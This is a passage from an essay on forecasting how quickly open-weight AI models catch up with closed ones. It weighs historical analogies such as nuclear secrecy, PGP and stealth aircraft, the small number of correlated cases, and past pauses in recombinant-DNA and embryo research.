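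One safeguard is to choose the cases and the features to compare before looking at the lags. Another is to ask people who disagree to nominate cases. It also helps to use each analogy to answer a narrow question. For example, PGP is good evidence of how fast a public file crosses borders, whatever one thinks about AI in general, and stealth aircraft are good evidence of how much stolen plans help a country that can't yet build the product.

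### Too few independent cases

Six cases are a small sample, and these six overlap. Stealth aircraft need jet engines, so China's difficulties with engines also delayed its stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union or China is an important follower in all three military cases. Bostrom's six races also overlap, since all involve the same two countries and four depend on large rockets.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the average as

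n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With six cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is 6/3.5, or 1.7. Nobody knows the true correlation, but even a moderate one leaves very little from which to calculate an average lag.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them acknowledge that there has been only one nuclear age and that we can't see what would have happened otherwise. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases aren't closely similar. It can supply concepts, show which policies are unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

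This is a good defence of using nuclear history to think about policy, but a weaker one for using it to forecast, because a concept can be useful without helping to predict a date. The six technologies are better evidence of what can slow diffusion than of how long the next case will take. Large studies, such as Mansfield's study of 48 products, are a safer source of averages, although they cover ordinary commercial products.

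### Whether AI's own record is enough

The most serious objection is that forecasters no longer need historical cases such as jet engines to forecast AI. Researchers have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models many times, and that lag is what forecasters want to predict. Green and Armstrong's rule also supports this objection, because it uses only the closest analogy, which for a new AI model is the previous one.

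This objection is right about the next few months, if nothing important changes. The 90% in the worked forecast isn't based on older technologies. But AI's record includes no year in which every leading open-weight developer stopped publishing, so we can't use it to judge how likely that is or what would follow.

Green and Armstrong describe a decision that went wrong in a similar way. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on Milford Haven, a port in Wales, as the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Even a close analogy, if its record is short, can be an excellent guide to ordinary years while providing almost no evidence about rare events.

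People have tried several times to stop the open sharing of knowledge about older technologies. The American government kept many details of its wartime bomb designs secret despite Soviet spying, while the NSA failed to stop academic work on cryptography in the 1970s. In the same decade, biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. According to Vermeer, researchers everywhere observed the pause, which ended after attendees at a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules.

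Three attempts are too few to tell whether the chance of a halt in AI is 10% or 40%, but they suggest what to look for. The wartime government controlled the scientists and had a reason they accepted. The biologists were a fairly small group who agreed about the danger. A later generation of scientists called for a pause on editing human embryos but agreed less about the ethics, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

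Open-weight AI is currently closer to the embryo case. Its developers work in rival countries, disagree about the risks and often gain commercially from publishing. Vermeer notes that many signatories of a proposal to pause AI research ignored it, but thinks an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious could change the outcome. A forecaster should therefore lower the 80% sharply after a serious attack that used an open-weight model, or if China began to restrict publication, even if the latest measured lag were only two months.
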